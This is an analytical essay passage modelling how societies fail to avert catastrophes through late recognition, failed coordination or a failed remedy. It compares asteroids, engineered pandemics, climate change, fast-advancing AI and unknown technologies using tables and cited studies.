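Shortening either of two delays may be enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose that a threat leaves 20 years to act, and that recognition takes 12 years, agreement 10 and deploying the remedy 5. The remedy arrives 7 years too late, and shortening either recognition or agreement by 8 years would have been enough. If we blame each delay for the share of the disaster that removing it would have prevented, recognition and agreement each get 100% of the blame.

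Deployment is different, because even an instant deployment would have come two years late. But it still mattered, because if deployment had taken three years instead of five, cutting either of the other delays by five years would have been enough.

The example also shows that the deadline for recognising a threat depends on how long the later steps take. Agreement and deployment would take 15 years, so people had to recognise the threat by year 5. If they could have agreed in three years, recognition in year 12 would have been soon enough. Estimating *u* therefore requires some idea of how long agreement and deployment will take.

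A model of a lake fishery illustrates this point in more detail. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) describes how the ecologists Reinette Biggs and Stephen Carpenter and the economist William Brock studied whether warning signs, such as larger swings in fish numbers, would come early enough to prevent a collapse. The signs rose sharply only once the collapse had begun, which was early enough if fishing was the cause and managers reduced it very quickly. The warning usually came too late if the cause was shoreline damage, which people can repair only gradually. The researchers suggested deciding in advance what level of an indicator should trigger action, much as Grace suggests building a fire alarm before there is a fire.

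A little extra delay can also make a sudden difference. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates an authority that reacts to out-of-date information about a population, which adapts to the authority's actions. The population stayed stable about 90% of the time when the information was two steps old, but mostly ran out of control when the information was three steps old. The steps do not correspond to months or years, so the result does not show how fast a real government must respond. But it suggests that a government that has kept up so far may be closer to failure than its record implies.

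To apply this to real threats, researchers would need to measure the delays separately. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other AI with a physical body, proposes tracking how long information takes to reach regulators, how long institutions take to respond, and how long it takes to help the people affected. It leaves the measuring to future pilot projects.

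### When one failure makes the other likelier

The model works only if *k* is the chance of failed coordination among societies that have recognised the threat. An average over all societies can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all societies are good at responding and half are bad:

| Society | Fails to recognise | Fails to coordinate | Gets through both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 20% | 76% |
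| Bad | 35% | 80% | 13% |
| Average | 20% | 50% | 44.5% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a 40% chance of getting through both steps. The true figure is 44.5%, because the two failures tend to happen in the same societies, so more societies avoid both. If the remedy fails 20% of the time, the overall chance of success is about 36% instead of 32%. The same correlation made Carlsmith's estimate worse, because he multiplied chances of failure.

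The two failures can also be negatively correlated. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to come from a race that everyone can see, where *u* is 10% and *k* is 90%, or from a hidden flaw, where *u* is 90% and *k* is 10%. Each failure averages 50%, which suggests a 25% chance of getting through the two steps, but the actual chance is 9% on either path. For a similar reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against multiplying one universal set of factors. It separates AI systems with the wrong goals from human misuse, failures within organisations and competitive deployment, since these can have different causes and need different safeguards.

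The two failures can occur together, and one can also cause the other. The threshold experiments suggest that people cooperate better against a danger when they know more clearly what it is. In the first example, halving *u* raised the chance of success from 32% to 36%. If the same work also lowered *k* from 50% to 40%, the chance would rise to 43%. If it lowered *k* to about 33%, it would help as much as halving *k* directly. Whether to spend money on science or on diplomacy may therefore depend on how much negotiators would benefit from better evidence.

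Poor coordination can also make recognition worse. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how tests detect dangerous abilities in AI systems. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *r*, a system *d* units past the danger threshold has an exp(−*r* × *d*) chance of still being undetected. One unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% when *r* is 2 and 61% when *r* is 0.5.

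In their scenario with the lower rate, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%, but it rises to 40% if testing becomes much weaker shortly after the threshold is crossed. They chose these numbers only to illustrate the model, but they expect competition to push companies to release faster and leave fewer resources for the most demanding tests. If they are right, an agreement to pay for such tests would improve recognition as well as coordination.

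Social pressure also makes it harder to distinguish late recognition from failure to coordinate. *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems* (Scheffer, Westley and Brock, 2003) models people who decide whether to support action by weighing how serious a problem seems against the discomfort of disagreeing with everyone else. When this discomfort is strong, most people stay passive as the problem grows, and then opinion changes abruptly.

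In a worked example of their model, with the strongest social pressure they plot and a moderate spread of opinions, only about 15% of people support action just before the change, and 99% do just after it. Without social pressure, 74% would have supported action at the same point. Many of the silent majority have therefore recognised the problem and are waiting for others to speak first.

Human behaviour can weaken the usual warning signs of an ecological collapse, according to *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of models that combine societies with ecosystems. In many of the models it covers, better warnings came from social data, such as social media or economic activity.

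### Five threats compared

These probabilities depend on the threat. Fast or invisible threats are harder to recognise in time. Coordination is harder when the remedy costs a lot, needs many actors or requires them to give up a large benefit.

| Threat | Speed | Visibility | Actors needed | Cost of the remedy | Prize for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Usually decades of notice | High, with telescopes | One | Moderate | None |
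| Engineered pandemic | Days to months | Low until people fall ill | One for a vaccine, all for reporting | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Small for most countries |
| Extreme climate change | Decades | Warming is visible, thresholds are not | All large emitters | Trillions of dollars | Large but shrinking |
| Fast-advancing AI | Months to years | Disputed | Leading developers and their governments | Delay to a valuable technology | Very large |
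| A technology nobody has thought of | Unknown | Very low at first | Perhaps few at first | Probably low at first | Unknown |

The next table turns these features into ranges, which are rough judgements that another person could reasonably choose differently. They apply only if the threat is real and would cause a catastrophe if nobody responded, so, unlike Ord's estimates, they don't indicate how likely the threat is.

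| Threat | *u* | *k* | *h* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 5–20% | 5–20% | 30–80% | 13–63% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20–70% | 30–70% | 30–70% | 3–39% |
| Extreme climate change | 5–30% | 50–80% | 10–40% | 8–43% |
| Fast-advancing AI | 20–70% | 50–90% | 30–90% | 0.3–28% |
| A technology nobody has thought of | 60–95% | 20–90% | 20–90% | 0.05–26% |

How far the ranges overlap gives a rough idea of how sure one can be about the weakest step. If every value in a range is equally likely and the three are independent, the chance that each step is the weakest is:

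| Threat | Recognition | Coordination | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Engineered pandemic | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Extreme climate change | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fast-advancing AI | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| A technology nobody has thought of | 69% | 16% | 16% |

A figure of 100% means only that the ranges do not overlap. If the ranges are wrong, so is the figure.

### Large asteroids: mainly the remedy

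Neither late recognition nor coordination failure is likely to be the main problem with a large asteroid. Astronomers already know of nearly all the large asteroids near Earth, although we might have only months of warning about a comet from the outer solar system. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) cites planetary defence specialists as an example of a committed minority that can assess a risk and propose preparations before everyone else is worried. One space agency could then act for the whole world.

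Our ability to deflect an asteroid is much less certain. An asteroid a kilometre wide would be roughly 240 times as heavy as the one NASA moved in 2022, assuming similar material. A very small push might be enough if we had decades of notice, but if we had only a year, there might be no rocket that could help.

This conclusion is fairly safe for the day an asteroid is found. But *h* is high partly because no government has paid for a test on a much larger asteroid. If each government is waiting for another to pay, the failure of the remedy is partly the result of an earlier failure to coordinate.

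### Engineered pandemics: it depends on the pathogen

For an engineered pandemic, no step is clearly the weakest. If the pathogen spread for weeks before anybody fell ill, recognition would be the main problem. If it killed quickly, it would be obvious within days, and the outcome would depend on whether countries shared information and had vaccines and protective equipment ready.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a threat a cascading risk if its damage grows in many steps. They recommend detecting such risks early, responding soon after detection, and slowing the spread. Slowing the spread can help as much as responding earlier. If infections double every three days, one case leads to 1,024 infections in 30 days, but if they double every six days, it leads to 32.

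Coordination is hard to summarise in one number here, because developing a vaccine requires far fewer countries than reporting outbreaks or keeping laboratories safe. An agreement also cannot bind a terrorist group, so *k* covers only the people defending against the attack. Since no step clearly dominates, spending money on all three makes sense.

### Extreme climate change: mainly coordination

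The case for blaming coordination is strongest for climate change, because governments have accepted the basic danger for decades and most of the remedies exist. Scheffer and colleagues argue that regulation takes longest when there is no central authority and when powerful groups benefit from the present situation. They give global warming as an example of both.

Recognition still gets up to 30% of the weight in the table because parts of the climate may have thresholds that nobody can locate. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) distinguishes the change people have already committed the planet to from the change that has happened so far. An ice sheet, for example, could be committed to melting long before most of it had melted. Slow systems like this may give no useful warning, because they are already committed to the change by the time it becomes visible. One such change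 can also set off another. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) gives the example of meltwater from Greenland shutting down a major Atlantic current.

There may still be time to respond after a threshold is crossed, because some of the committed change might never happen if temperatures fell again quickly enough. Earlier research suggested that the amount by which a system can safely exceed a threshold falls with the square of the time spent above it, so staying there twice as long would cut the safe excess to a quarter. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the limit is substantially lower than this for short overshoots. It also notes that an overshoot of the Paris targets would be short compared with the climate's typical response times.

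Better monitoring would therefore help less than one might hope. Greenhouse gas levels are more like the lake's damaged shoreline than its fishing, because people can reduce them only gradually, so governments would need to agree on large emissions cuts before a warning sign appeared. Late recognition would be the main failure only if the climate were far more sensitive than scientists now think.

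### Fast-advancing AI: probably coordination

For AI, recognition and coordination are both uncertain, and the remedy may be as weak as either. Coordination comes out weakest mostly because the potential gains are so large and because companies whose leaders accept the danger keep racing. But these ranges still leave about a one-in-three chance that the remedy is weaker, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

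Every step is harder when the threat develops quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives three examples of American provisions related to AI that took between 435 and 664 days to get from proposal to law, including a measure as small as training for government purchasing staff. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

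Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. Some apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question. In the model of how societies fail, this counts as a failure of the remedy, although slow legislation caused it.

For a leading company or country that wants to pause for safety work, rivals help set the response window. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how long a follower takes to catch up. If the leader stops, each month the gap, *G*, shrinks by the follower's own progress, *a*, plus a share, δ, that it closes by absorbing the leader's methods. The catch-up time is then:

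ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Suppose the leader is 12 units ahead and the follower makes one unit of progress a month. Without copying, the follower catches up in 12 months. If copying also closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up in about 8.

In the paper's scenarios, halving this diffusion of methods gives the leader 2.9 more months and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points. More than half of that reduction comes from the longer pause this makes possible. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months and lowers the probability by 4.8 points. These figures depend on the leader using the extra time to make AI safer, which a government could not simply assume. Rules that slow only the leader can increase the danger by letting the follower catch up.

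The middle of each range for AI gives a 45% chance of failed recognition, 70% of failed coordination and 60% of a failed remedy:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Halve *u* | 9% |
| Halve *h* | 12% |
| Halve *k* | 14% |
| Halve all three | 35% |

Even the best single improvement leaves failure very likely. A programme that combined safety research, better tests and agreements would reduce the chance of failure much more, so funding only the step that seems weakest would be a mistake.

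### Unknown technologies: recognition, partly by definition

People cannot negotiate over a danger they have not noticed, so recognition is the likely point of failure for a technology that does not yet exist. If *u* is 80%, halving it would triple the chance of success.

However, this result depends partly on how one describes the threat. People may still recognise a technology's dangers in time even if nobody has thought of the technology today. Three years before the first nuclear test, some physicists were already worried about igniting the atmosphere. Once people recognise a new danger, coordination might be easier than usual, because few companies or workers would depend on the technology yet. But it might be as hard as it is for AI if the technology would give a decisive advantage to whoever finished it first.

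*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* argues that preparing, detecting a danger quickly and responding are often more feasible than predicting exactly when a catastrophe will happen. For unknown technologies, this favours general precautions, such as channels for reporting alarming results and officials with the authority to pause an experiment during an investigation. Unlike a treaty on a particular weapon, these precautions do not require anyone to guess the next danger. But nobody could tell whether they had halved *u*, because the dangers they are meant to catch are still unknown.
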